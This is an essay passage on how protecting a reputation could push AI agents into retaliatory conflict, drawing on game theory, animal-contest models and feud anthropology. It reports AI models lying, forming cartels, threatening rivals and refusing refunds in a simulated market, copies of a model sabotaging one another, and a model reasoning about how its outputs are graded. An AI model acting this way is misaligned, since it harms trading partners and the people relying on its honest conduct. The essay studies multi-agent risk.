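# Reputation protection as a cause of conflict escalation among AI agents

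## How protecting a reputation could lead AI agents into conflict

AI agents are software systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction, and companies have begun to let them buy, sell and bargain with other companies' agents. An agent's reputation is what others believe about it based on its past conduct, including any recorded score. Concern for reputation usually discourages conflict, because an agent known to cheat loses trading partners. But it can also cause conflict when an agent benefits from seeming tough. Such an agent may retaliate for a small injury, even at a loss to itself, because backing down would encourage others to harm it again. People have long behaved this way in feuds and honor cultures, but whether AI agents could learn to do the same is an open question.

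Suppose two purchasing agents trade on an online marketplace. One buys for a chain of cafés, and the other buys coffee in bulk for a distributor and resells part of each lot to the cafés. A shipment arrives two days late, and the cafés lose $400 in sales. The distributor's agent offers a $250 credit in a comment thread that every buyer and supplier on the marketplace can read. Accepting it would cost the cafés far less than a dispute over the remaining $150, but the café agent also deals with thirty other suppliers, whose agents can now see how little a late delivery costs. If each of them delivers one more shipment late that year and settles on the same terms, the cafés lose another $4,500. The café agent therefore refuses the credit, posts the lowest possible rating and withholds payment on a second invoice. The distributor's agent could end the dispute by paying the remaining $150, but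 its other customers would then learn that a bad rating brings full compensation, so it cancels the cafés' next order instead.

The case is invented, but agents already do similar work. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for a month, with instructions to buy stock from wholesalers and make a profit. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) expect such agents to deal increasingly with other organisations' agents, including unknown counterparties on the open internet.

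*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of what can go wrong when many AI agents interact, defines conflict in a way that fits the coffee quarrel well. When parties' interests partly overlap, it counts as conflict any outcome that could be changed to make at least one party better off without making another worse off. A private payment of $325 would have left both companies better off than the dispute did. The obstacle was the audience, meaning the third parties who see or hear of a conflict and may deal with the contestants later.

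The hypothesis has four steps, none of which requires anything like anger or pride. First, an agent suffers an injury, such as a late delivery or a broken agreement. Second, others see how it responds. Third, they later treat the agent differently because of what they saw, so an agent known for retaliating is challenged less often. Fourth, something makes a successful response more likely to recur. Training can do this by adjusting the model toward whatever earned reward. Memory can do it without changing the model, if the café agent stores a note that refusing the credit brought full payment and reads the note before its next dispute. Companies can do it by keeping the agents that lost them the least money and replacing the others; Hammond and colleagues list this kind of replacement among the selection pressures on AI systems.

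Evidence for the hypothesis is mostly indirect, because researchers have tested its steps separately and usually for other purposes. A large experiment in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) bears on one step, the claim that an agent's observed conduct changes how others later treat it. Chen put language models into societies of eight, split them into two arbitrary groups, let them divide points among their peers for ten rounds, and then measured how each divided ten points when it could also keep some. The history of play increased favoritism toward the agent's own group on 13 of 15 OpenAI models, on most of them by 3.5 to 8 points. When a stingy member of the agent's own group competed with a generous outsider, eleven models sided with the outsider. So agents do read records and act on them, but these were records of generosity, and no agent in the core experiment could benefit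 from having retaliated. The newest models also reacted least. After live play, GPT-6 Astra split its points evenly in 590 of 592 replies, although a scripted history of polarized groups did change how it divided them.

### Two kinds of reputation

An agent has a reputation for cooperation when others believe that it helps, keeps agreements and does not exploit others. It has a reputation for resolve when others believe that it will fight or retaliate if challenged, even when doing so harms its own interests. The same act can improve the first reputation and damage the second. If the distributor's agent pays the full $400, buyers learn that it compensates them for its mistakes, but also that it gives way under pressure. Credibility is the degree to which others believe an agent will do what it threatens or promises. It supports both reputations, because a promise to refund and a threat to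 cancel each depend on it.

Hammond and colleagues call reputation "dual-use" for this reason. They recommend giving agents unique identifiers, which would allow reputation systems to develop, but they concede that an agent could use such a system to become known for carrying out threats even when doing so harms itself. They doubt that this would often benefit the agent, because it must absorb the harm from each threat it carries out and also escape punishment. The survey also gives a milder example that few people would call a fight and that is probably closer to everyday commerce. A seller protects its reputation for resolve by turning down a low but still profitable offer in order to get better offers later.

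If other suppliers avoid quarrelsome customers, the café agent's toughness will lose it trade and raise the prices it pays, but if they merely look for customers they can safely short-change, toughness will benefit it. A finding that reputation makes agents behave better is therefore weak evidence about disputes in which agents earn their reputation by standing firm. For example, *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) studied language-model agents in a game about shared resources. Giving the agents a memory of one another's reputations reduced a form of deceit that the researchers call backstabbing, although the overall rate of lying did not change. This is encouraging for cooperation, but it does not establish what the same memory would do where other agents reward resolve.

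### Signs of honor-like escalation

AI agents can escalate a conflict, each response more harmful than the last, for reasons unrelated to reputation. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of a model received incompatible instructions for the same piece of software. They quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another. Clashing goals and a wrong guess about intent were enough to cause the escalation. Three signs, which together define honor-like escalation, help identify the cases in which reputation is the cause.

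One sign of honor-like escalation is that an agent loses more by responding to an injury than it lost from the injury, not counting any future losses the response might prevent. If the café agent gives up $900 of trade over a $150 shortfall, it shows this sign even if its estimate of $4,500 in future losses is correct. Honor-like escalation can therefore leave the agent better off, which is partly why it is hard to train away.

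Another sign that an agent is protecting its reputation is that it responds more harshly when others can observe it. An experimenter can check this by running the same dispute in a private channel and in a public thread, then comparing the harm done.

The remaining sign is that the agent treats conceding as a loss of standing, and so turns down terms it would otherwise accept. The cleanest check holds the money fixed and changes only what acceptance would signify. An agent that takes $250 as a "goodwill discount" and refuses $250 as "final settlement of the complaint" is responding to something other than the $250. (An agent's written reasoning may also mention how a concession would look, but such reasoning is an imperfect guide to what drove the choice.)

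Each of these signs alone has more ordinary explanations. An agent may overspend because it miscalculates, or turn down a settlement because it misread its instructions. It may behave differently in public because it thinks its readers are grading it. This last explanation deserves some weight because Anthropic reports, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, that the model has a tendency to reason about how its outputs will be graded, though with apparently modest effects on its behavior. Concern for a reputation for resolve becomes the more likely explanation when all the signs appear in the same dispute.

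### How agents are made and where they carry standing

The agents discussed here are built on large language models. Developers first train the model to predict text, which exposes it to an enormous amount of human writing. Anthropic lists the training data for Opus 4.8 as public material from the internet, public and private datasets, and text that other models generated. A second stage, post-training, shapes the model into an assistant. Much of the recent gain in agents' abilities comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts a task, a program checks the result, and training makes successful behavior more likely. Reid and colleagues describe how developers then surround the model with a harness, which runs a loop of planning, acting and observing the outcome, and a scaffold, which supplies tools and often a memory. Without a memory, an agent starts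 each dispute with no record of earlier ones, so it cannot retaliate for them or learn that retaliation worked.

It is unclear how much reputation AI agents now have to protect. Anthropic writes that they enter the market "with no reputation to lose", which is true of many, but they have ways to build one. Agents of one company can share notes on past partners. In an Anthropic experiment, 45 agents looking for software flaws used a common forum and reviewed one another's findings. Since January 2026, a public registry called ERC-8004, which runs on the Ethereum blockchain and two others, has let anyone record an identity for an agent and has let the agent's clients rate it.

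Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined this registry up to mid-May and counted more than 170,000 registered agents and 150,000 ratings. Some of the registry's rules could feed a feud, a series of reprisals in which each party sees its own act as a response to the last. Any party may reply publicly to a rating. A client may withdraw a rating, but the record stays visible with a flag on it, so the next counterparty can still see the quarrel even if it ended in agreement.

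In practice the scores carry little information. Only 3 to 15 percent of the registered agents, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file and a working service behind it. Xiong and colleagues judged that 59 to 91 percent of reviewers belonged to coordinated groups of fake identities. They put the median cost of fabricating or destroying a reputation at under six cents on Ethereum and under half a cent elsewhere. *AgentValve* (2026), which proposes limiting what agents can spend based on such scores, reports that one top rating is enough to lift the typical rated agent past a trust threshold of 90. It also warns that a buying agent may base its decision to pay directly on the score.

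Agents have reason to defend a rating that affects their income, even if it is inaccurate. But cheap ratings weaken the part of the hypothesis about reputations for resolve. A bad review that costs a third of a cent does little to build such a reputation, because it doesn't show that its author will accept a loss to retaliate. Withholding payments or cancelling orders can show that willingness.

### Three routes to the behavior

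An agent might retaliate to protect its reputation because training rewarded it for doing so, because it imitates the people whose writing it learned from, or because it infers from the situation in its prompt that retaliation would benefit it. These causes can combine. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Agent Behavioral Science* that the model, its setting and the feedback it receives together produce an agent's behavior, and that studying the model alone will miss much of it. Distinguishing the causes is still useful because changing the training data will not fix a problem caused by a marketplace's rules.

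Reward is the route with the most suggestive evidence from deployed models. Hammond and colleagues argue that competitive training could select for vengefulness, particularly where a system's score depends on doing better than others. Something like this may have happened at Anthropic. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) recounts that the company had trained Claude models in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated market where agents run competing vending businesses, the models then lied, formed cartels, threatened rivals and refused refunds. Anthropic left the training out of Opus 4.8 and the behavior disappeared. The comparison is informative but rough, since the company removed both kinds of training together and the two models differed in other ways. Threatening a rival also falls short of retaliation. The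 improvement did not last. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) calls the next model, Claude Fable 5, a step back toward the earlier ones, and the company's explanation is that models misbehave when training rewards it and rationalize what they do. This route will probably matter more in future. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicts that developers will train agents jointly, whereas many now rely on elaborate prompts to make them cooperate.

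AI agents might retaliate because they learned to from human writing, which is full of revenge. Hammond and colleagues note that models pick up human biases from this writing, possibly including vengefulness and the mistaken belief that one side's gain must be the other's loss. *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (2026) compared disputes between language models with disputes between people, and found that the models returned cooperative moves more consistently than people did and competitive moves less often. The models also differed among themselves, with GPT-4 escalating fairly readily and Claude almost always calming things down. One would expect neither result if agents simply copied human quarrels. Post-training may be masking a habit learned from human text, but if so, the masking is fairly effective. Anthropic similarly says that models have inherited the content of the human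 history of norms and reputation without necessarily acquiring the dispositions it produced.

The remaining explanation is that agents reason from their situation, which an experimenter can test by keeping the model fixed and changing the prompt. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) did this with four models over 320 games. War broke out in 65 percent of the baseline games, compared with 81.3 percent when the researchers added more actors and 42.5 percent when the agents could communicate. When the agents knew that the game would last exactly ten periods, every game ended in war. The models were the same in every condition, so training and imitation alone can't explain the differences. But the result for games with a known end fits poorly with a concern for resolve. As the last period approaches, there are fewer future challengers to deter, so an agent fighting for its reputation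 should have less reason to fight. The researchers think a fixed end undermines cooperation, which would mean that these agents went to war because a reputation for cooperation was no longer worth keeping.

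## Theoretical models of when retaliation pays

In the coffee dispute, the café agent had to compare the cost of refusing the $250 credit with the cost of the extra late deliveries that accepting it might invite. A simple formula expresses this comparison. It is an illustration rather than a published result, and it leaves out a good deal that the models discussed below include. Retaliating pays when:

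cost of retaliating < d/(1 − d) × Δp × L

L is the agent's loss each time someone challenges it. Δp is the amount by which backing down raises the chance of a challenge in every later period. The discount factor d, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to a loss in the next period relative to the same loss today. Backing down adds a discounted expected loss of d × Δp × L in the next period, d² × Δp × L in the period after that, and so on. The right-hand side of the formula is the sum of this infinite series.

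If d is 0.9, Δp is 0.2 and L is 10, the sum is 9 × 0.2 × 10 = 18. An agent that has suffered a slight worth 1 therefore benefits from retaliating as long as it loses less than 18 by doing so. The formula includes what others would conclude from a failure to respond but not the size of the slight, so a quarrel over reputation can start from almost nothing.

Δp depends on the size of the audience. Suppose that thirty suppliers read the public thread and that each contributes equally to the 0.2. If only three read it, Δp falls to 0.02 and the most that the agent should spend falls from 18 to 1.8. If nobody else reads it and the two parties never meet again, Δp is zero and retaliation is only a loss. Forgetful observers also lower the limit. If they have an even chance of forgetting the concession in each period, the agent should use 0.45 in place of 0.9, which lowers the limit from 18 to about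 1.6.

Retaliation can also damage the agent's reputation for cooperation. If it lowers the chance of a deal worth 10 by 0.1 in every later period, the agent loses 9 in future trade, and the original limit of 18 falls to 9. The victim may also hit back, as the distributor's agent did when it cancelled the order. The formula also takes Δp as given, but it isn't obvious why a supplier should learn anything from an earlier concession, since retaliating costs the café agent money whatever it did last month. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s.

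### The chain-store paradox

*The Chain Store Paradox* (Selten, 1978) describes a chain store that faces potential competitors one after another, each in a different market. Each competitor decides whether to enter, and if it does, the chain either shares the market or starts a price war. In the version in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982), a competitor that stays out receives 0, and the chain receives a, which is greater than 1. If the competitor enters and the chain shares the market, the competitor receives b, which is between 0 and 1, and the chain receives 0. If the chain starts a price war, the competitor receives b − 1, which is a loss, and the chain receives −1.

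Selten showed that the chain cannot frighten off later competitors by fighting the first few if everyone is rational and knows the payoffs. In the last market, the chain has no later competitor to deter, so it gives in and the competitor enters. In the second-last market, fighting cannot change what happens in the last, so the chain gives in there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier market in turn, so every competitor enters and the chain never fights. In terms of the formula, Δp is zero because a concession only confirms what everyone already knew. Selten called the result a paradox because he did not expect well-informed people to play this way, and he thought that explaining real behavior would require a theory of limited rationality.

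Kreps and Wilson kept the players rational but changed what the competitors know. In their version, the chain has a small chance of being tough, meaning that it loses 1 by giving in and nothing by fighting. Its costs may be unusually low, or its owner may enjoy a fight. Only the chain knows whether it is tough, so an ordinary chain can gain by imitating a tough one. Because only an ordinary chain ever gives in, a single concession reveals that the chain is ordinary, and every later competitor enters.

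When n competitors in this game have yet to decide, the next one stays out if it believes the chance of a tough chain is greater than b^n. This rule comes from working backward from the last competitor, which knows that an ordinary chain will give in, so it faces a fight only if the chain is tough. If it puts that chance at p, it expects to receive b − p from entering, and it stays out when p is greater than b.

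The second-last competitor faces a greater risk of a fight, because an ordinary chain might also fight to mislead the last one. When p is below b, the ordinary chain fights just often enough that a fight raises the last competitor's estimate to exactly b, the level at which it doesn't care whether it enters. By Bayes' rule, the overall chance of a fight is then p/b. The second-last competitor stays out if p/b is greater than b, which means p is greater than b². Each additional competitor multiplies this threshold by b.

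Kreps and Wilson work through a case in which b is 0.5 and the competitors initially see a 10 percent chance that the chain is tough. Competitors stay out while their estimate is above a threshold, which is 6.25 percent when four of them remain and 12.5 percent when three remain. Everyone therefore stays out until three are left, whether the chain began with ten markets or a thousand, and then the third-last competitor enters. An ordinary chain fights that entry one time in three, and if it does, the estimate rises to 25 percent. Even an initial estimate of one in a thousand would protect the chain for most of a long game, because only the last nine competitors would ever consider entering.

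This answers the question about Δp, but only if observers judge harshly. Kreps and Wilson assume that competitors treat any concession as proof of weakness and never change their minds afterward. They admit that this assumption is somewhat arbitrary and that milder ones would also work, though only within limits. In their example, an ordinary chain would fight only if an early concession would push the estimate below one in sixteen. If observers excused the occasional concession, the chain would have no reason to fight. Experimenters could show AI agents records that differ only in one concession to measure directly whether they judge one another this harshly.

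An ordinary chain protecting its reputation becomes more likely to give in as the end approaches. Before then it is willing to fight but rarely has to, because competitors stay away. A reputation for resolve can therefore keep the peace when only one side has one. In Kreps and Wilson's second model, a single competitor has repeated chances to enter, and each side is unsure of the other's payoffs. Since both now have a reputation to protect, each may keep fighting in the hope that the other will give up first, even if it is virtually certain at the start that both will lose money in the short run. The coffee dispute fits this second model, because each company had other trading partners reading the thread.

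### When observers decide who gets what

The observers in the chain-store game only decide whether to challenge the chain. *Better Feared than Loved* (Long, 2015) models observers with more power, who divide a surplus between two parties in each of two periods according to how tough each party seems. Either party may attack, which destroys the surplus for that period but improves the winner's reputation, because a tough party is more likely to beat a weak one.

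One sharing rule that Long uses gives each party its own reputation divided by the sum of the two. Suppose that observers see a 2 percent chance that a newcomer is tough and a 50 percent chance that its rival is, and that tough parties always beat weak ones. If peace holds, the newcomer receives about 4 percent of the surplus. If it attacks, it gives up that 4 percent now for a 26 percent chance of winning, and a win would raise its later share to 75 percent. Its average share in the second period would be about 20 percent. The attack is therefore worthwhile unless the newcomer cares very little about the future, although it costs the rival 96 percent of a period's surplus. (These numbers are an illustration of Long's rule.)

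New AI agents, which often have little reputation to lose, are in a similar position. But the incentive exists only where customers or partners reward toughness. Long's examples are princes, rebel groups and criminal gangs, whose supporters have reason to side with whoever frightens them most, whereas a company choosing a coffee supplier normally has no such reason.

The newcomer in this example attacks to prove that observers have underestimated it. Long found a second motive when each party knows its own strength but observers do not. If observers expect a strong party to attack, they treat peace as a sign of weakness, so the more feared party may attack to protect its reputation. An agent that treats a concession as a loss of standing, which is one of the signs of honor-like escalation, may therefore be correctly predicting how others will react.

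### Why watching can lead to more fights

Observation might still reduce fighting, because anyone who has seen a dangerous rival win can avoid it. Rufus Johnstone, a biologist at Cambridge, tested this idea in a 2001 model of animals that watch one another's contests. He started from the Hawk–Dove game, in which two animals compete for a resource of value v. A dove gives way to a hawk, which takes the whole resource. Two doves have equal chances of getting it without a fight. Two hawks fight, with equal chances of winning, and the loser suffers harm c, which is greater than v.

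Hawks do well when they are rare and badly when they are common. The population settles when the fraction of hawks is v/c, where v is the value of the resource and c is the harm from losing a fight. If v is half of c, half the animals are hawks, and a quarter of all meetings are between two hawks and become fights.

Johnstone then added eavesdroppers. According to Scientific American's *Eavesdropping Increases Violence Among Animals*, eavesdroppers play dove against an animal that won its last contest and hawk against one that lost. *Kin Selection and the Evolution of Social Information Use in Animal Conflict* (Baker, Dall and Rankin, 2012) gives formulas for an extended version of the game, which is the same as Johnstone's original when the animals are unrelated. In that case, with the resource again worth half the cost of losing, the formulas give a population of 50 percent hawks, 40 percent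 eavesdroppers and 10 percent doves.

Hawks won their last contest about 69 percent of the time in this population, and doves only about 6 percent. An eavesdropper therefore gives way to most of the hawks it meets. But it fights hawks that lost their last contest, and it fights other eavesdroppers if each has seen the other lose. Fights between two hawks still occur in 25 percent of all encounters. Fights between a hawk and an eavesdropper add 12.5 percentage points, and fights between two eavesdroppers add 6.25. In total, 43.75 percent of encounters lead to fights, compared with 25 percent when nobody could watch.

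In the model, animals that can watch each other's contests choose to fight 70 percent of the time, up from 50 percent. If they ignored their opponents' records, 49 percent of meetings would become fights. Watching helps them avoid some of those fights with dangerous rivals, but not enough to offset the extra aggression. Johnstone, quoted in Scientific American, explains that a good image "effectively adds to the value of the contested resource". A winner gets the resource and also an easier contest next time. The average payoff per meeting, measured as a fraction of the harm from losing a fight, falls from 0.125 to about 0.03.

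The result depends on an assumption that contests between hawks are settled by luck. *Social Eavesdropping* (Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt, 2007) assumes instead that animals differ in strength and the stronger one always wins. A fight does more harm to closely matched animals, because it takes them longer to find out which is stronger. In the groups of three that the paper analyzes, the third animal watches the first fight. Eavesdropping then reduces the number of fights, because weaker animals learn that the winner is probably stronger than they are and avoid fighting it. The effect disappears if all the animals have the same strength.

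The effect of reputation among AI agents therefore depends on what a record of past disputes would reveal. If an agent wins disputes because its company can afford to wait for payment, other agents can learn from its record that they can't win against it, and they will probably have fewer disputes with it. If it wins by luck or stubbornness, Johnstone's result is more likely to apply. Many agents run on the same few models and use similar tools, so they may differ less in bargaining ability than animals do in strength, though their companies' resources can differ widely.

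Baker and colleagues also modeled animals that are more likely than chance to meet others with the same inherited strategy. At the same ratio of value to cost, their formulas imply that hawks die out once this excess probability, called relatedness, passes one third, and that all fighting ends when it reaches about 0.6. Evolution restrains related animals because harm to a relative reduces the spread of the shared gene. Two copies of one model that meet in a marketplace and earn profits for different customers have no equivalent reason to spare each other, unless a developer trains them on the results of both sides.

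### Honor strategies and the police

Nobody in these models can ask an outsider for help. Nowak and colleagues (2016), in *The Evolutionary Basis of Honor Cultures*, added that possibility in a computer simulation of honor cultures. They placed agents on a grid of 100 rows and 100 columns. Each agent could interact with 48 neighbors and, on average, one more distant contact. Four strategies began with a quarter of the population each:

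- Aggressive agents attack others who seem weaker.
- Honor agents always fight back, even against a stronger opponent.
- Rational agents fight back if they believe they are stronger and otherwise surrender.
- Interest agents call the police.

Each agent has a strength (its resources) and a reputation (how likely others think it is to fight and win by its own efforts). Others can see its reputation but not its strength. Challenges come mostly from aggressive agents and occasionally from honor agents, and an agent with a strong reputation receives fewer of them. The two agents' relative strengths determine their chances in a fight.

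| Target's response | Challenger's reputation | Challenger's strength | Target's reputation | Target's strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fights and wins | Falls | Large loss | Large gain | Medium loss |
| Fights and loses | Small gain | Medium loss | Moderate gain | Large loss |
| Gives up | Gains more than by winning a fight | No loss | Falls by the same amount | Much smaller loss than from a lost fight |
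| Calls the police, who come | Falls as after a lost fight | Largest loss | Falls more than by giving up | No loss |
| Calls the police, who do not come | Gains more than from a surrender | No loss | Falls sharply | Large loss |

In Nowak and colleagues' model, a target that fights gains reputation even if it loses, because standing up to a stronger attacker counts as a sign of courage. Agents die if their strength falls below a threshold, or at random from old age. A new agent then usually copies the strategy of one of the dead agent's contacts. Strategies that keep their users alive therefore spread, although no individual agent learns.

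Nowak and colleagues varied the effectiveness of the police and the toughness of the environment. Effectiveness, the chance that the police come when an agent calls, ranged from 0 to 100 percent. Toughness, the share of maximum strength that an agent needs to survive, ranged from 5 to 60 percent. The researchers ran ten simulations of 50,000 steps for each of 5,500 combinations, or 55,000 simulations in all, and averaged the results over the last 30,000 steps.

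Honor agents survived when the police were ineffective, even in very tough environments. Once the police came more than half the time, interest and rational agents replaced all but a very small number of them. Aggressive agents survived under the same conditions as honor agents, which suggests that each strategy depends on the other. In a run with toughness at 25 percent and police effectiveness at 5 percent, aggressive agents spread first by preying on those who would not fight. Clusters of honor agents then formed at the edges of their territory and drove them out. With few aggressors left, honor agents still bore the losses from fights that rational agents avoided, so rational agents took over. The rational agents were easy prey, and the aggressive agents returned. Nowak and colleagues compare this cycle to the rise and fall of predators and prey in the Lotka–Volterra equations, a standard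 model in ecology.

They also removed the honor agents. When the police were weak, only aggressive agents survived, so the honor strategy had been limiting violence as well as causing it. In another set of runs, they fixed the honor agents' reputations at birth, so that fighting back could no longer improve them. Honor agents then died out in every condition. This is fairly direct evidence that the strategy works in the simulation by discouraging later attacks, as the cost formula suggests.

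### Does calling the police have to cost reputation?

The most questionable rule is that an agent loses more reputation by calling the police than by surrendering, even if the police come. Nowak and colleagues justify this by observing that people see calling the authorities as a sign that someone will never fight. That is plausible in a society that already has an honor culture, but the simulation is supposed to explain how such a culture arises. Building one of that culture's attitudes into the rules makes the explanation partly circular.

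As a rough illustration with invented numbers, suppose that an agent loses 1.5 units of strength on average by fighting, 2 units if it calls the police and they fail to come, and nothing if they come. If callers and fighters face the same number of challenges, callers lose less strength than fighters once the police come more than 25 percent of the time. If callers face three times as many challenges because they lose reputation, the police must come more than 75 percent of the time for callers to lose less. This suggests that the reputation penalty could greatly widen the range of conditions in which honor agents do well.

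The penalty for callers probably matters much less when the police almost never come. A caller then suffers a large loss and discourages nobody, whatever others think of its character. The broad finding that honor strategies need weak authorities should therefore hold without the penalty, but the 50 percent figure probably would not. Nowak and colleagues report that their results hold when they change the parameters, the rate of aggression and the network. The run with fixed reputations doesn't isolate the penalty's effect, because it also removed the honor agents' reward for fighting. A direct test would remove only the penalty for callers.

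One could even argue for the reverse of the rule, because a challenger in the simulation loses more strength when the police arrive than when it loses a fight. If the police are reliable, a sensible aggressor should fear an agent known for calling them more than one known for fighting. The model cannot represent this because its reputation measure covers only what an agent can do alone. On a marketplace for AI agents, a buyer that always takes disputes to the operator might deter dishonest suppliers without retaliating. This would depend on how quickly the operator acts and whether other agents see a complaint as a sign of weakness.

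### When two reputation systems meet

Everyone in Nowak and colleagues' simulation judges reputation by the same standard. *Culture Clash* (Fouka and Schläpfer, 2022) examines encounters between members of two groups that track different behavior. One group tracks a reputation for punishment, which improves when a member punishes someone who cheated and worsens when the member lets it pass. The other uses image scoring, which lowers an agent's reputation for any harmful or unhelpful act, whatever the reason.

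Two players meet in each round and decide whether to contribute to a joint project. Each contribution produces a return that they split evenly, and players differ in how much contributing costs them. A player may also opt out of the project. Afterward, each can pay to punish the other. Players come from groups so large that the same two rarely meet again, so only reputation can make cooperation worthwhile.

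Either system can support cooperation within a group. Under image scoring, players with low costs contribute in order to keep a good record, and they avoid anyone with a bad one. Under a reputation for punishment, players contribute when they meet someone known for punishing and cheat anyone who is not. This gives them a reason to punish even when it costs more than the injury was worth. The most a player should pay has the same form as the cost formula at the start of this section:

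highest cost worth paying = dG/(1 − dG) × R/2

Here d is again the discount factor, R is the return from one contribution, and G is the share of players who will cooperate if they fear punishment. A known punisher gains R/2 whenever it meets such a player. Suppose R is 1.5, d is 0.9 and punishment inflicts a loss of 0.5. If the costs of contributing are spread evenly over the range the model allows, G is two thirds. It is then worth giving up as much as about 1.1 to inflict that loss.

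Cooperation can extend to meetings between groups if both use the same system, although the conditions are somewhat stricter. It breaks down if the systems differ. Members of the punishing group always cheat outsiders, because the outsiders never punish and their own group does not care whether they cheat. Some members of the image-scoring group still contribute because they fear punishment, but they receive nothing in return. They all avoid members of the other group if they can.

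Fouka and Schläpfer also considered whether sharing information would solve this. Shared records make the two groups behave like a single large group if both use the same system, but change little if the systems differ. A member of the punishing group can now look up whether a partner is honest, but can still safely cheat an honest partner who never punishes. The same problem could arise between two AI marketplaces if one records whether agents honor contracts and the other records whether they respond to breaches. A combined database will not make their agents cooperate unless the agents have a reason to care about both kinds of record.

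Fouka and Schläpfer looked for signs of this pattern in real societies. They had no direct measure of reputation systems, so they used the share of a society's folklore that concerns revenge and punishment. For governments and rebel groups from different ethnic groups, a difference in this share that was one standard deviation larger was associated with a probability of conflict 0.25 standard deviations higher. Neither differences in stories about violence or cheating nor reliance on herding explained this association. Immigrants in Europe were also more likely to report discrimination against their group when revenge was more prominent in the folklore of their country of origin than in that of the host country.

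These are correlations with an indirect measure, and civil wars are very different from a game between pairs of strangers. The model also explains cheating and avoidance better than feuds, because only one side ever punishes when the two systems meet, so the players cannot trade reprisals. A feud is more likely where both sides believe that their own observers will penalize them for not retaliating for an injury. Fouka and Schläpfer show that two punishing groups can cooperate, but their game lets players punish only once in each meeting and doesn't let them respond to a punishment.

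### How much observers know

These models assume that observers have information about past behavior, usually for free. *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* (Berger and De Silva, 2021) studies a game in which observers must pay for it. A challenger may take a defender's property, worth v, or respect it. If the challenger takes it, the defender may yield or fight, and a fight costs each of them c on average. Before deciding, the challenger can pay a small amount to check the defender's past behavior.

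Deterrence is unstable because checking lowers a challenger's payoff. If every defender fights, a challenger already knows it will meet resistance and gains nothing by checking. Challengers therefore stop checking and respect everyone's property. Defenders then never need to fight, so their willingness to fight can drift downward unnoticed until taking becomes profitable again. Berger and De Silva show that, by the usual test of evolutionary stability, the only stable outcome is for challengers always to take and defenders always to yield.

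Deterrence is more likely to emerge when the analysis follows how individuals revise their strategies over time. If challengers can see only a defender's most recent response, deterrence develops from most starting points, as long as challengers lose little by checking that response compared with what they lose by fighting. At first, defenders benefit from being known as fighters because many challengers check. Most of these challengers later switch to respecting everyone's property without checking. In a simulation of 10,000 agents, about 70 percent of challengers ended up doing this, and about 20 percent kept checking. Defenders can also keep a tough reputation easily, because challengers who check leave known fighters alone, so those defenders rarely have to fight again.

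Giving challengers more information had the opposite effect. If they can see a long record, they can estimate how often a defender fights and leave alone only those who fight often enough to make taking unprofitable. This critical frequency is v/(c + v), where v is the value of the property and c is the loss from a fight. It is 40 percent if v is 1 and c is 1.5. Defenders have no reason to fight more often than that, so they all end up fighting at about the same rate. Challengers then gain too little from checking records to justify the effort. They stop checking, defenders start yielding, and eventually all challengers take. This happened in a simulation in which challengers could see 35 past actions. As Berger and De Silva lengthened the record, the defenders' payoffs fell gradually at first and then collapsed.

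This seems to conflict with Kreps and Wilson, whose competitors see every earlier move and are deterred anyway. The results differ mainly because observers treat a mixed record differently. In the chain-store model, one concession outweighs any number of fights, so the chain cannot keep its reputation by fighting only some of the time. Berger and De Silva's observers care about the average, so a defender can concede often and still seem tough enough. Kreps and Wilson also assume that observers give up nothing to get information and that some chains might really be tough.

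The collapse of deterrence ends the fighting only because victims stop defending themselves, so it is not clearly a success for a designer who wants less retaliation. It would be worse for the café agent than the occasional dispute. The collapse also suggests that a longer public record does not necessarily make a reputation for resolve more valuable, and that how agents summarize the record may matter as much as its length.

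Real agent records can also be less reliable than the ones in this model, whose simulations allowed for mistakes about reputation at a rate of only one in a thousand. In the public registry described earlier, a majority of reviewers appeared to be fake, so an observer may learn almost nothing from a record, even if it is easy to check. None of these models has observers who must decide whether the evidence of a fight is genuine.

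### From models to learned behavior

In each of these models, retaliation follows from assumptions about what agents gain, what others can see and how agents get their strategies. The assumption about how agents get their strategies is the hardest to carry over to AI. Kreps and Wilson's players work out an equilibrium, Nowak and colleagues' agents inherit strategies from their neighbors, and agents in Berger and De Silva's simulations copy the strategy that has made their friends richest. A language model's behavior comes instead from its training, memory and prompt.

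The length of a training episode could therefore matter more than the size of the audience. If a developer scores each negotiation separately, the score excludes the profits from deterring later challengers. In training, d is then effectively zero, and the agent has no incentive to spend even 1 on retaliation, although it might still have learned to retaliate from human writing. If the developer instead scores a year of trading in a market where other agents remember past disputes, retaliation can be profitable.

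Even then, training might not produce the strategy. Retaliation costs money immediately and brings a return only after other agents have noticed it and changed their behavior. In Berger and De Silva's model, a population in which almost everyone takes and yields at the start stays that way, because the first defenders to fight suffer losses from repeated fights without deterring anyone. An AI agent that tried retaliating in a similar market would earn less than one that gave in, and training would discourage retaliation before it could become profitable.

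## Field studies of feuds and honor cultures

Anthropologists and historians have studied many societies in which people faced a version of the café agent's choice, with lives at stake and no court to turn to. Their records can help test the models' assumption that people who let an injury pass suffer for it later. The records also show that feuding societies usually had ways to end a feud, which most of the models leave out.

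### How a feud ran in Montenegro

The anthropologist Christopher Boehm described a standard case, Montenegro, in *Blood Revenge* (1984), after studying feuds there in the field and in archives from 1964 to 1966. According to Otterbein, another anthropologist of feuding, Boehm wanted to develop hypotheses that would apply to any feuding society. *First my brother, then a blood-taker, then my brother forever* (Ergaver, 2017) adds names, dates and prices from settlements that clans made between the fifteenth and nineteenth centuries. Montenegrin households belonged to clans, and men stayed in their father's clan when they married. Household heads and chieftains could settle a quarrel inside a clan, but a quarrel between clans had no obvious judge because the Venetian and Ottoman authorities largely left such matters to local custom.

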